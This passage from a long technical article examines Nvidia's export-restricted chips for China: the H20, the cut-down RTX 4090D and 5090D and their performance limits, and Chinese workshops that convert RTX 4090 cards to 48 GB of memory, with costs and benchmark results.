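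All of this is workaround, because the tensor cores themselves are no faster than before.

### Selling the H20, twice

UNIKO's Hardware reported that Nvidia had postponed the H20's launch from late 2023 to 2024, with mass production due in the second quarter. According to Mujtaba, Nvidia began taking orders in February 2024 at around $12,000 per chip, and the H20 and its other compliant chips were expected to bring in $12 billion. Mujtaba attributes the demand to Huawei's inability to fill all its orders and to better software support for Nvidia's chips. Shilov reported that H20 sales were growing by 50% every quarter.

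At $12,000 each, a million H20s would cost $12 billion. Together they would have the computing rate of about 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.2 million H100s. A government that looked only at computing rate would therefore judge the shipment much less significant than one that also considered memory. The US government moved towards considering memory in April 2025, when it began requiring a licence for H20 exports. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended that month, somewhat less than it had first expected.

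Nvidia reportedly considered cutting the H20 down again. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China* described a version due within two months with much less memory, the one feature that made the H20 attractive. The US government's change of course in July removed the immediate need for this version.

Nvidia seems to have expected strong demand when sales were about to resume. It ordered another 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer TSMC, on top of a stock that analysts put at 600,000 to 900,000, according to 羅.

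The next obstacle came from Beijing, where China's internet regulator wanted to know whether American chips contained backdoors, hidden ways for the US government to gain access, according to Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). 羅 cites a Bloomberg report that the authorities then told companies to avoid the H20 for government and national-security work, while Tom's Hardware says that they effectively banned purchases. Nvidia replied that the H20 was not a military product and that China had never relied on American chips for government operations.

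Security may not have been the only motive. SemiAnalysis argues that Beijing wants control over the hardware its AI runs on, and a ban on the H20 would send orders to Huawei whether or not the chip has a backdoor. In the short run, some of the demand went to second-hand A100s and H100s. Tom's Hardware reported a surge of interest in these chips, which Chinese companies rebuilt into inference systems. Even the A100, the older of the two, computes more than twice as fast as an H20.

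Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen almost to zero by the time small shipments of H200s arrived in 2026, according to *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

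## RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D: fewer cores in one, a computing limiter in the other

The H20 had to stay below a TPP of 2,400 because Nvidia sells it for data centres, whereas the 2023 rule exempts gaming cards below 4,800. The RTX 4090 exceeded that limit by 10%, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China*. At the end of December 2023 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D, which has fewer cores, to replace it in China. A year later it announced the RTX 5090D, which kept every core of the RTX 5090 but had a much lower AI rating.

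| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090D | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMs | 128 | 114 | 170 | 170 |
| Small arithmetic cores | 16,384 | 14,592 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
| Rated top clock (MHz) | 2,520 | 2,520 | 2,407 | 2,407 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 24 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,008 | 1,008 | 1,792 | 1,792 |
| Power limit (watts) | 450 | 425 | 575 | 575 |
| 8-bit computing rate (trillion operations per second) | 661 | 588 | 838 | 594 |
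| TPP | 5,285 | 4,707 | 6,704 | 4,750 |
| Performance density | 8.7 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 6.3 |

The figures for the uncapped cards come from Nvidia's descriptions of the two chip designs. Most figures for the capped cards come from HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*, which took them from Nvidia's Chinese website, and from TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025). The capped cards' 8-bit rates are estimates, explained below, and the last two rows are calculated with the rule's formulas.

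All four densities are above 5.92, so the 4090D stayed out of the upper tier only because Nvidia sold it as a gaming card. It has twice the TPP of the H20.

### Fourteen fewer SMs

NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second on dense matrices, which gives a TPP of 660.6 × 8, or 5,285. The 16-bit rate of 330.3 trillion gives the same result. (The 16-bit rate halves when the chip keeps its running totals in 32 bits, but the rule counts the highest rate.) The 4090D has the same rated clock speed and 114 SMs instead of 128:

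5,285 × 114 / 128 = 4,707

This is 2% below the threshold. With the 14 SMs went 56 of the 512 tensor cores, leaving 456. The cut amounts to 10.9% of the cores, not the 12.8% in TechNode's *Nvidia launches Chinese version of RTX 4090 to bypass US regulations* (2023) and several other reports. (The higher number looks like a slip. The 1,792 missing cores are 12.28% of the 4090D's own total, and someone may have dropped a digit.)

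Nvidia cut slightly more cores than it had to. The SMs come in pairs, and TechPowerUp counted 57 active pairs on the 4090D against 64 on the 4090. With 58 pairs, the TPP would have been 4,789, which was still legal, but raising the clock speed by more than about 0.2% would have put the chip over the limit.

Nvidia could also have met the limit on paper by keeping all 128 SMs and lowering the rated clock to about 2,285 MHz, for a TPP of 4,792. But owners of gaming cards routinely raise the clock speed, and the tools they use to do so cannot increase the number of SMs.

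### Which barriers are confirmed

On launch day, TechPowerUp listed the measures meant to stop buyers from turning the RTX 4090D back into an RTX 4090. Besides disabling SMs, Nvidia had reportedly given the chip a different code and the card a different device ID, which prevents owners from installing the RTX 4090's BIOS. It had also limited performance in the firmware and the driver, and set a lower limit than usual on overclocking (running a chip above its rated clock speed).

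The missing SMs are the best-confirmed restriction, since Nvidia published the lower core counts. Nvidia has not said how it disabled the SMs, but it probably used fuses, as on other reduced versions of its chips.

Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D GPU For China Tested* lists the RTX 4090D's chip as AD102-250, while the RTX 4090 has the AD102-300. The code only names the grade of chip and wouldn't by itself stop anyone from modifying the card.

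The claims about the device identity and the BIOS block come from TechPowerUp's report. They are plausible, but the measures would protect little. Another card's BIOS might raise the power limit or change the clock speeds, but it would not re-enable SMs disabled by fuses.

Reviewers ran into a software restriction on overclocking the RTX 4090D. In their AI tests, the card never fell further behind the RTX 4090 than its missing cores would explain, so they found no sign of a hidden firmware or driver limit on AI work.

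### A tenth of the cores, a twentieth of the speed

In January 2024, the Chinese review site Expreview tested a 4090D made by GALAX. The results below come from its review, as reported in Mujtaba's article, Appuals' *The RTX 4090D is Only 5% Slower than the RTX 4090* and the Taiwanese article *中國專屬 RTX 4090D 顯卡實測現身,遊戲和 AI 比正常版約慢 6%*.

| Test | 4090D slower than 4090 by |
|---|---|
| Games, ordinary rendering | 5.5% |
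| Games, ray tracing | 5.8% |
| Games, with AI-generated frames | 5.0% |
| 3DMark graphics tests, average | 6.7% |
| Procyon AI test, floating-point numbers | about 5% |
| Procyon AI test, whole numbers | 2.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, images of 512 × 512 pixels | 10% |
| Stable Diffusion, larger images | as little as 0.9% |

The gap is small partly because the 4090D's memory is as fast as the 4090's but serves fewer cores. Power is probably another reason. Nvidia cut the power limit by a smaller percentage than the number of SMs, so the 4090D has 3.7 watts per working SM, compared with 3.5 for the 4090. When a program pushes both cards to their power limits, the 4090D can run its SMs slightly faster.

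In Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images, Expreview found a smaller performance gap for large images than for small ones. This is odd because larger images need more arithmetic, which should make the missing cores matter more. The 10% gap for small images is close to the share of cores Nvidia removed.

With language models, too, the 4090D should match the 4090 at some tasks and be slower at others. Either card takes 14 milliseconds to fetch a model of 14 billion parameters at one byte each, so both generate text for a single user at the same speed. Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes at least 85 milliseconds on the 4090 and 95 on the 4090D.

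### Fifty megahertz

TPP rises in proportion to clock speed, so a small overclock is enough to carry the 4090D past the threshold:

2,520 MHz × 4,800 / 4,707 = 2,570 MHz

That is an increase of 50 MHz, or 2%. Card makers appear to have taken this margin into account. Mujtaba attributed the GALAX card's lack of a factory overclock to the risk of breaching the limit again. Other makers used part of the margin. ASUS's *ROG-STRIX-RTX4090 D-24G-GAMING* lists a faster mode at 2,550 MHz, which gives a TPP of 4,763, and MSI's *GeForce RTX™ 4090 D 24G GAMING X SLIM* has one at 2,535 MHz. With the 58th pair of SMs enabled, the ASUS mode would have reached 4,846, so disabling that pair may have given Nvidia's partners this margin.

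Expreview overclocked its GALAX card despite rumors before the launch that Nvidia had locked overclocking altogether. It raised the clock by 200 MHz before software restrictions stopped it, according to T0@st in *GALAX GeForce RTX 4090D Tested*. That increase is four times what the threshold allows, and at 2,720 MHz the TPP would be about 5,080. The 8% higher clock improved synthetic test results by only 2.3%, probably because the power limit stayed at 425 watts.

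A few months later HKEPC, a review site in Hong Kong, overclocked the ASUS card much further. The card uses the board ASUS made for the RTX 4090, and ASUS's own software let the reviewer raise the power limit to 600 watts. With the clock up by 200 MHz and the memory running 14% faster, the score in 3DMark's Speed Way test rose from 9,846 to 10,818, TechPowerUp reported. Brosdahl writes in *Overclocked ASUS RTX 4090D Seen Surpassing Reference Edition RTX 4090* that the overclocked card beat Nvidia's reference RTX 4090 by 6% in that test and by 2% in another. HKEPC concluded that Nvidia forbids card makers to preset an overclock but lets users apply one. The presets on the ASUS and MSI cards suggest that Nvidia allows card makers some overclocking too.

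Brosdahl notes that most 4090Ds have locked power limits, so the ASUS card was an exception. Even a high limit did not guarantee a large gain. Expreview got just 3.7% more performance out of a Zotac card that is allowed to draw up to 530 watts. HKEPC's gain came partly from the faster memory, which Nvidia had never capped, and was measured in graphics tests, not AI. Mujtaba, in *Overclocked NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D GPU Matches The RTX 4090 FE*, reports that the overclock raised peak power draw to 558 watts, 31% above the standard limit.

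Overclocking the 4090D partly reverses the cut, because it raises the chip's own computing rate. The 14 SMs are still off, however, and RTX 4090 owners can overclock too. The 4090D, with 114 SMs, has to run at 2,830 MHz to match the 4090's rated computing speed.

HKEPC's card peaked at 3,045 MHz with 200 MHz added, which suggests that it could briefly reach about 2,845 MHz without overclocking. Nvidia's cards often run above their rated clock when they have power to spare, so a 4090D could briefly exceed a TPP of 4,800 as sold. The card's official TPP is unaffected because it depends on the peak rate Nvidia publishes, which is based on the rated clock.

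### The RTX 5090D keeps its cores

Nvidia had to remove much more performance from its next flagship, the RTX 5090. It advertises the card at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, which is the rate for 4-bit numbers and sparse matrices. The rate for dense matrices is half that, 1,676 trillion. Multiplying 1,676 by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704, 40% over the threshold.

Nvidia rates the 5090D at 2,375 trillion operations per second. If it counts these operations in the same way, the dense rate is 1,187.5 trillion and the TPP is 4,750, which is 1% below the limit. The published rating covers only 4-bit arithmetic, but the limit applies to the highest TPP at any bit length, and the uncapped card also reaches 6,704 at 8 and 16 bits. Nvidia must therefore have slowed 8-bit arithmetic to below 600 trillion operations per second and 16-bit arithmetic to below 300 trillion. The 8-bit estimate of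 594 trillion in the first table assumes an equal cut at every bit length.

If Nvidia had removed cores again, it could have left at most 121 of the 170 SMs active, or 120 if it disabled them in pairs. With 120 SMs, the card would have had 15,360 small cores, only 5% more than the 4090D, and Chinese gamers would have had little reason to buy it. Nvidia instead limited only AI arithmetic, which spared gamers the loss in performance. In a Tom's Hardware comparison (*RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W*), a standard 5090D scored 0.6% to 1.7% higher than a 5090 in three graphics tests, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

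The size of the cut suggests that Nvidia used an adjustable rate limit rather than switching off tensor cores. Switching off one of the four tensor cores in every SM would leave a TPP of 5,028, which is still too high, and switching off two would leave 3,352. A rate limit can reach 4,750 much more easily.

The clock speeds of the cards on sale also suggest a limiter. Gigabyte's *GeForce RTX™ 5090 D GAMING OC 32G* runs at 2,550 MHz, 6% above Nvidia's reference speed. ASUS's *ROG ASTRAL 夜神 RTX5090 D O32G GAMING* runs at 2,580 MHz, with a faster mode at 2,610 MHz. If the AI rate rose with the clock, as it does on the 4090D, the ASUS card would have a TPP of about 5,090 in its default mode. Yet ASUS lists the same 2,375 trillion operations as Nvidia. ASUS may have copied the number, but it had kept its 4090D preset 20 MHz short of the threshold, so it more likely knew that a limiter holds down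 the 5090D's AI rate whatever the clock speed.

The limiter's location is less clear. Before the launch, AleksandarK described the card in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D "China Edition"* as a regular RTX 5090 with modified firmware. Tom's Hardware at first called Nvidia's method a mystery, then placed the limit in the driver in its overclocking report. A driver limit would be easier to remove than a firmware limit. The driver and firmware may also enforce the limit together.

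### The three-second lock

Shortly before the card went on sale, a user called Omonob on the Chinese hardware forum Chiphell described a harsher restriction than a lower AI rate. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*, the post claimed that the 5090D locks its performance after three seconds when it detects AI inference or cryptocurrency mining. Generative AI was apparently exempt, which seems inconsistent with a lock on inference. Owners would also be unable to overclock the card, change its power limit or use several cards together. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* also listed using several cards as a trigger for the lock.

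Chiphell had been wrong about such a card before. Just ahead of the 4090D's launch, another poster there wrote that Nvidia had cut only the tensor cores and left gaming performance unchanged. HotHardware corrected this once the real specifications appeared. (It would have been a fair description of the 5090D.)

The claim about overclocking also proved false. ASUS and Gigabyte made factory-overclocked models, and one enthusiast modified the board of a 5090D to run it at 3.4 GHz, where it drew 1,000 watts and gained 15% in one graphics test. A team called OGS reached 3.65 GHz with a supercooled GALAX card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's nerfed China-edition RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.6GHz*. Ordinary owners may not be able to match that result because OGS used a special BIOS from Nvidia, but it shows that Nvidia could loosen some of the card's limits with different firmware.

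Most of these were graphics tests, which don't measure AI performance. One of OGS's records was in GPUPI, which calculates digits of pi on the card, so at least that card could do sustained non-graphics arithmetic. However, GPUPI doesn't use tensor cores, and the special BIOS might have disabled a lock.

There are reasons to doubt the lock on AI work that Omonob described. If the card stopped working properly after three seconds, Nvidia would not have needed to set its rating within 1% of the threshold. A lock would also have to distinguish AI jobs from games, because games use the tensor cores continuously for DLSS, Nvidia's technique for generating part of the picture with AI. *NVIDIA 推出中國版 RTX 5090D,遊戲效能跟標準版一樣* asked whether even the lower AI rate would slow games that use DLSS. Nvidia said gaming performance was the same as on the 5090.

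None of this rules out the lock. LHR, Nvidia's earlier limiter for cryptocurrency mining, also had to recognise a type of program. Tom's Hardware noted that people soon found ways around LHR, and thought the same might happen with this lock.

Removing the 5090D's limiter would gain much more than overclocking a 4090D. It would raise the AI rate by 41%, to a TPP of 6,704, and the card's SMs all work, since games already use every one of them. The unlock of tensor-core limits that TechSpot reported in October 2026 covered the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, but not the 5090D.

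### A second version with less memory

After the US government stopped unrestricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia warned Chinese card makers that supplies of the 5090D's chip might end too, according to TechPowerUp. In August, Nvidia replaced the 5090D, which had been on sale for about half a year, with the RTX 5090D V2.

The RTX 5090D V2 has the same cores and AI rating as the RTX 5090D, but Nvidia cut the memory from 32 gigabytes to 24 and its bandwidth from 1,792 gigabytes per second to 1,344. The recommended price did not change, although many shops charged more (Pabia, 2025, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Launched in China for Same Price*).

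Pabia attributes the smaller memory to US export rules. But the 2023 formulas don't include memory, so the government's objection to the H20's memory bandwidth is a more likely cause.

The second cut affects AI users by reducing the card's memory speed and capacity, rather than its computing power as the first did. Reading a 20-gigabyte model from memory takes 11 milliseconds on the 5090D and 15 on the V2, so a single user waits a third longer for each token. A 28-gigabyte model no longer fits on the V2.

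Nvidia made this cut by disabling four of the chip's 16 memory channels, each of which normally serves one two-gigabyte memory chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*. Soldering four more memory chips to the board would not restore the bandwidth unless someone also re-enabled the channels. Nvidia left all the RTX 4090's memory channels working on the 4090D, and workshops in China have sold versions of that card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

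## How a 24 GB RTX 4090 becomes a 48 GB card

The 2023 export rule set no limit on memory. Nvidia chose the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes for its own commercial reasons. Its workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada, uses the same chip design with 142 SMs instead of 128 and has 48 gigabytes. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* gave its price as $7,000, more than four times the RTX 4090's list price of $1,599. Gamers Nexus argues that Nvidia keeps memory small on gaming cards to sell people a more expensive model. Most games need less than 24 gigabytes, according to Hardware Corner's *First Teardown*, so the smaller memory affects gamers much less than people who run language models.

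Workshops in China have found a way to double the RTX 4090's memory from 24 GB to 48 GB. This does not reverse any cap, because the RTX 4090 never had 48 GB. The card's computing rate and its TPP of 5,285 stay the same. Even the limits the US government later added for the H20 and H200 concern memory speed, not size. Steve Burke, the editor of Gamers Nexus, told ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* that it seemed naive for the US formula to leave out both memory speed and size.

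### Twelve memory chips become twenty-four

The RTX 4090 has 12 two-gigabyte memory chips, all on one side of the board. Doubling its memory takes 24 chips, because the card uses GDDR6X memory and, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2X VRAM for AI workloads* points out, nobody makes a four-gigabyte GDDR6X chip. An older card, the RTX 3070, was simpler to upgrade. Harper's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* describes how VIK-on, a Russian PC technician, took one from 8 to 16 gigabytes on its original board by swapping in bigger chips.

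The processor has only 384 data wires for memory, 32 for each of the 12 chips. Clamshell mounting gets around this by placing the chips in pairs, one on each side of the board, and giving each chip half of the pair's wires:

- Standard card: 12 chips × 32 wires = 384 wires, and 12 × 2 = 24 gigabytes
- Converted card: 24 chips × 16 wires = 384 wires, and 24 × 2 = 48 gigabytes

Each of the original card's 384 memory wires carries 21 billion bits per second, for a total of 1,008 gigabytes per second (384 × 21 ÷ 8). Viperatech, a reseller, lists a converted card with the same number of wires and the same memory speed, so its total is also 1,008 gigabytes per second.

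Nvidia uses clamshell memory too. The previous-generation RTX 3090 has 24 places for memory chips, 12 on each side of the board, and reached 24 gigabytes with one-gigabyte chips. TechPowerUp reported that the RTX 4090's chip supports 24 gigabytes of GDDR6X or 48 gigabytes of another type of memory. But the converted cards have 48 gigabytes of GDDR6X, a combination Nvidia never sold on this chip, so the 24-gigabyte figure evidently described Nvidia's products and not a limit of the chip.

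With two-gigabyte chips, 48 gigabytes is also the most an RTX 4090 can hold. There has been talk of a 96-gigabyte version, but TweakTown noted that it would need four-gigabyte chips, which don't exist.

### A new board for an old processor

An ordinary RTX 4090 board has no memory connections on its back, so the conversion requires moving the processor and memory to a different board. Gamers Nexus filmed a Chinese repair shop doing this in 2025. The donor RTX 4090 had already been repaired six times and still worked, but the shop expected its board to fail again. The technicians unsoldered the processor and the 12 memory chips, gave them fresh solder and mounted them on a new board with 12 more memory chips. About two hours after they started, the card ran with 48 GB.

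This shop routinely replaces processors in its repair work, and one of its staff called this the easy part. A third-party supplier makes the boards with the power circuitry already installed, and the shop buys them online. Tom's Hardware describes a similar kit that sells for about $142 in China and includes a cooler. The board may be a modified RTX 3090 design. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* found that it strongly resembles Nvidia's boards of that generation but could not confirm the connection.

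The extra memory can be bought or salvaged. VIK-on, who converted an MSI RTX 4090, took the additional 12 chips from broken graphics cards and paid nothing for them.

Factories in China were moving RTX 4090 processors to new boards before anyone was known to be doubling the memory. After the 2023 rule, TechPowerUp reported, they took the processors and memory off gaming cards and put them on boards with coolers suited to servers. They wanted a thinner card, because a standard RTX 4090 can be three and a half slots thick, which makes it hard to fit several into one machine. The converted card in the teardown takes up two slots. Once a factory was having its own boards made, adding memory positions on the back was a fairly small step.

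### The leaked BIOS

The card also needs a different BIOS, because the standard one describes 12 memory chips on one side of the board. According to Tom's Hardware, the firmware also checks at startup that the device identity it expects matches the one in the GPU. Anyone converting the card therefore needs a BIOS that describes 24 memory chips and passes this check on the RTX 4090, which Nvidia had no reason to publish.

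The method grew out of repair work. In the era of the RTX 20 series, which Nvidia launched in 2018, enthusiasts found that they could switch off individual memory channels. Repairers could then get a card with one or two bad channels working again using the rest. This led to some odd products, such as an RTX 3090 with 20 gigabytes instead of 24 and an RTX 3070 Ti with six instead of eight, which are the sizes one would get by switching off two channels. The people modifying the firmware then realised that they could also increase the memory size.

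In an early attempt, VIK-on put 22 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 2080 Ti, which normally has 11, and altered the settings so that the card's BIOS would accept the larger amount. TechPowerUp reported that the card started but was unstable, and the screen flickered.

For the RTX 4090, VIK-on used a leaked BIOS that someone had modified. Harper writes that the new board came with it already loaded, while Tom's Hardware has VIK-on loading it. There are three accounts of where such files come from:

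- My Computer, a Russian YouTube channel that took a converted card apart, pointed to a breach at Nvidia in which hackers obtained internal tools. Tom's Hardware's report on the teardown explains that these tools can switch off faulty channels and write a new memory size to the firmware without invalidating its checksums or digital signatures. TechSpot also thinks that modders are probably using information from the 2022 hack of Nvidia.
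- VIK-on speculated that Nvidia leaked the files itself.
- A participant in the TechPowerUp forum thread *Graphics cards overpriced, I know, lets mod 4090's to 48 gig* believed that no modified BIOS was necessary, because the RTX 40 series already had settings for more memory, perhaps left over from the L40, a data-centre card with 48 gigabytes.

The breach is the most plausible of these explanations. VIK-on gave no evidence for a deliberate leak, which would have undercut Nvidia's own workstation cards. The forum participant relied on machine translations of Chinese posts, and the L40 uses GDDR6, which is slower than the RTX 4090's GDDR6X and would probably need different settings. Still, the evidence for the breach is also second-hand, and nobody has publicly traced the RTX 4090 file to a particular stolen tool or document.

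The repairers told Gamers Nexus that Nvidia sometimes changes its firmware to block a modification. This has not worked on the RTX 4090, and the converted cards run with Nvidia's ordinary drivers.

### What a conversion costs

Tom's Hardware priced the parts as follows:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| New board and cooler | $142 |
| 12 memory chips at $24 each | $288 |
| RTX 4090 at its original list price | $1,599 |
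| Total | $2,029 |
| Typical price of a finished card in China | $3,320 |

The $1,291 difference has to cover shipping, about two hours of skilled work, equipment, any failures and profit. But the list price is probably too low, because Nvidia could no longer freely sell the RTX 4090 in China. At $2,000, the price TechPowerUp reported around the time of the ban, the difference shrinks to $890. Customers of the shop that Gamers Nexus visited avoid this problem by bringing their own cards.

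Prices for finished cards vary. That shop put them at a little over 20,000 yuan (about $2,800). TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* describes a liquid-cooled version. A Russian store asked 370,000 roubles ($4,400) for the card in the teardown, and Viperatech listed one at $3,800 in 2026. At $3,320, a converted card costs $69 per gigabyte of memory, compared with $67 for an RTX 4090 at list price and $146 for the RTX 6000 Ada.

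China leads in this work partly because skilled labour is cheap there. At least one American shop also modifies memory, although Burke did not know of any. A buyer in the forum thread *HL15 + Nvidia RTX 4090* got a 48-gigabyte card from a shop in the United States.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on 24 and 48 gigabytes

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 38.9 gigabytes in the common 4-bit format, according to Hardware Corner. That is more than the 35 gigabytes needed for four bits per parameter, because the format also stores scaling factors for small blocks of parameters.

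The model doesn't fit on a standard RTX 4090. Suppose the owner keeps two gigabytes free for the conversation and puts 22 gigabytes of the model on the card. The other 16.9 gigabytes have to stay in the computer's main memory, where the main processor does the calculations for that part. In a good desktop PC, with the kind of memory that My Computer used for its tests, the main memory delivers at most 96 gigabytes per second, less than a tenth of what the card's memory does. As in the H20 example, the minimum time per token for a single user is the time it takes to read the model:

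24 GB card: 22 / 1,008 + 16.9 / 96 = 0.022 + 0.176 = 0.198 seconds

48 GB card: 38.9 / 1,008 = 0.039 seconds

The standard card generates at most five tokens per second, and the converted card 26. Five tokens per second is slower than most people read. Nearly all of the standard card's delay comes from the part of the model that doesn't fit in its memory. The converted card is five times as fast even though its processor and memory speeds are unchanged.

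The converted card also has about 9 GB left over. At the earlier rate of 1.3 GB per 8,000 tokens for a model of this size, that is enough for a conversation of roughly 55,000 tokens, minus whatever working space the software needs.

In this calculation, the conversion does not speed up a model that fits on both cards. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 19.1 gigabytes in the same format, and each card takes 19 milliseconds per token.

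The owner could also run the larger model by compressing it further, to between two and three bits per parameter, but its answers would be worse. Another option is to buy a second RTX 4090. Two standard cards at list price cost $3,198, slightly less than one converted card, and have the same total memory and twice the computing rate. But the list price was hard to get, especially in China, and two cards take up much more room and can draw 900 watts instead of 450. Space and power both matter to someone fitting as much memory as possible into a server.

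### Tests of finished cards

The most careful published measurements are in *Testing the 4090 48GB* by main-horse, a developer who had remote access to a machine with seven converted cards. A converted card could report 48 gigabytes of memory without having that much, so main-horse copied more than 24 gigabytes of data to the card and back. The data came back intact.

The processor was as fast as expected, reaching 170.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second with running totals kept in 32 bits. This is slightly more than the rated 165.2 trillion, presumably because the processor ran above its rated clock speed.

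Generating text tests the card's memory bandwidth. The 48 GB card ran a model of 8 billion parameters at 61 tokens per second and one of 13 billion at 36, with both models stored at two bytes per parameter. It read about 916 and 931 gigabytes per second from memory, or 91% and 92% of its rated bandwidth. The larger model used 26.7 gigabytes, so a standard 24 GB RTX 4090 could not have held it at that precision. An RTX 6000 Ada, at more than twice the price, ran the same model at 33 tokens per second, and main-horse concluded that someone running language models at home has almost no reason to buy the more expensive card.

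Results for image generation were similar. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the converted card completed 3.36 steps per second, compared with 3.51 for a standard RTX 4090 and 2.8 for the RTX 6000 Ada, which slowed down to stay within its power limit. The conversion probably did not cause the 4% deficit against the standard card, because main-horse had to store some of the numbers in a larger format on the converted one.

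In My Computer's teardown, the processor held about 2.7 GHz at 70°C and the memory reached 86°C during half an hour of heavy graphics work. The fan ran at over 5,000 revolutions per minute and produced 65 decibels, which the reviewer compared to an aeroplane. The card is this loud because it uses a blower, a cooler with a single fan that pushes air along the length of the card. The repair shop offers no other kind of cooler. Blowers suit server racks, where the noise matters less because people don't work beside the cards.

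Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's “Modded” GeForce RTX 4090 With 48 GB VRAM Finally Gets Tested*, expected an unverified board design to be flawed and took these tests as confirmation, but the only flaw they show is the noise. The article also reports that the card ran Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, without trouble. This is limited evidence for the extra memory, since a 4-bit version of the model would also fit on a standard 24 GB card.

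It is much less clear how often the cards fail. The repair shop puts its success rate at 99%, but that counts cards that work when they leave the bench. The card in the film started at the first attempt, which the technicians called lucky. TweakTown warns that nobody can guarantee such cards will remain stable over time, and none of the published tests ran for more than a few days. Hardware Corner also notes that the memory in My Computer's card looked new, but the processor may have come from a used card.

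### What the extra memory does not bring

The conversion doesn't change the card's memory bandwidth, so reading the full memory takes twice as long, 48 milliseconds instead of 24. A model that fills the 48 GB therefore generates answers more slowly than one that fills 24 GB. The conversion doesn't make the card calculate faster either. Processing a 2,000-token prompt with the 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 1.7 seconds at the rated 16-bit speed, however much memory is free.

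The RTX 4090 has no NVLink, and moving its processor to another board does not add it. When main-horse's seven cards added up partial results, each exchanged data at about 17 gigabytes per second, compared with about 160 for DeepSeek over the H800's capped links. A modified driver from the company Tinygrad lets standard RTX 4090s send data directly to one another, and main-horse at first expected it to work on the converted cards too. According to a later correction, it does not, because of a limit on how much of a card's memory the computer can address directly.

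Four converted cards cost about $13,300, not much more than the $12,000 that Nvidia reportedly asked for an H20 data-centre chip in early 2024. Together they have twice the H20's memory, the same memory bandwidth and nine times its 8-bit computing rate. They are clearly the better deal for running four separate copies of a model that fits into 48 gigabytes. But if one large model were split across all four, the cards would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, whereas an H20 can exchange data with other H20s over NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second.

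The 48 GB card still uses gaming-card memory. Data-centre chips like the H20 use HBM, stacks of memory placed next to the processor, with built-in error correction. An occasional wrong bit can spoil a calculation that runs for weeks, though it may not matter to someone chatting with a model at home. Nvidia offers no warranty on the modified cards, and Hardware Corner expects the quality of the work to vary between workshops.

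### The same treatment for a capped chip

The RTX 4090D was a convenient donor because it was sold legally in China. An AI enthusiast who posts as 青龍聖者 found 48-gigabyte versions for rent at AutoDL, a Chinese cloud company, and learned that they had been circulating since the end of June 2024. They reportedly sold for around $2,500, or $685 more than the ordinary card. If the parts also cost $430 then, $255 was left for labour and profit. In 2025 the price ranged from 20,000 to 40,000 yuan ($2,735 to $5,470), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*.

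According to ITC.ua's *NVIDIA RTX 4090D video cards with 48 GB of internal memory*, the first report had no photograph but gave a memory bandwidth of 937 gigabytes per second. That is 7% below the standard card's rating but close to what main-horse measured on converted RTX 4090s, so it is probably a test result from memory running at its normal speed.

The conversion is a workaround that leaves the TPP at 4,707, but for some jobs it helps far more than restoring the 14 missing SMs would. With the 70-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form, a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090D can generate up to 26 tokens per second for a single user, the same as a converted RTX 4090 and five times as many as an uncapped RTX 4090 with its original 24 gigabytes. It reads the prompt more slowly than the converted RTX 4090 because it has fewer cores. A 2,000-token prompt takes at least 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.7 on the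 converted RTX 4090.

It is unclear which BIOS these cards use. TechPowerUp reported at the launch that the RTX 4090D's device ID blocks the RTX 4090's BIOS. If that is right, the converters must also have had a 48 GB BIOS for the RTX 4090D, or a way around the check.

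## Converted cards as an industry

The 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 and 4090D are the best-known products of a trade that now covers four generations of Nvidia gaming cards. Some workshops still convert one card at a time for customers who bring their own. Others run production lines that strip new gaming cards and rebuild them for servers, often without adding memory.

### From 22 to 48 gigabytes

The table lists the main models, with prices from several points in 2025 and 2026. The prices for the RTX 2080 Ti and the two 4080s come from TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted*, and the RTX 5090 price comes from WhatPSU's *Custom GeForce RTX 50-Series Blower-Style GPUs Emerge on Taobao*.

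| Card | Original memory (GB) | Memory after conversion (GB) | Price | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 | 22 | about $500 | $23 |
| RTX 4080 SUPER | 16 | 32 | 9,200 yuan (about $1,300) | $41 |
| RTX 4080 | 16 | 32 | over 10,000 yuan ($1,480) | $46 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 48 | $3,320 | $69 |
| RTX 4090D | 24 | 48 | 20,000 to 40,000 yuan ($2,735 to $5,470) | $57 to $114 |
| RTX 5090 with blower | 32 | 32 | 28,999 yuan ($4,158) | $130 |

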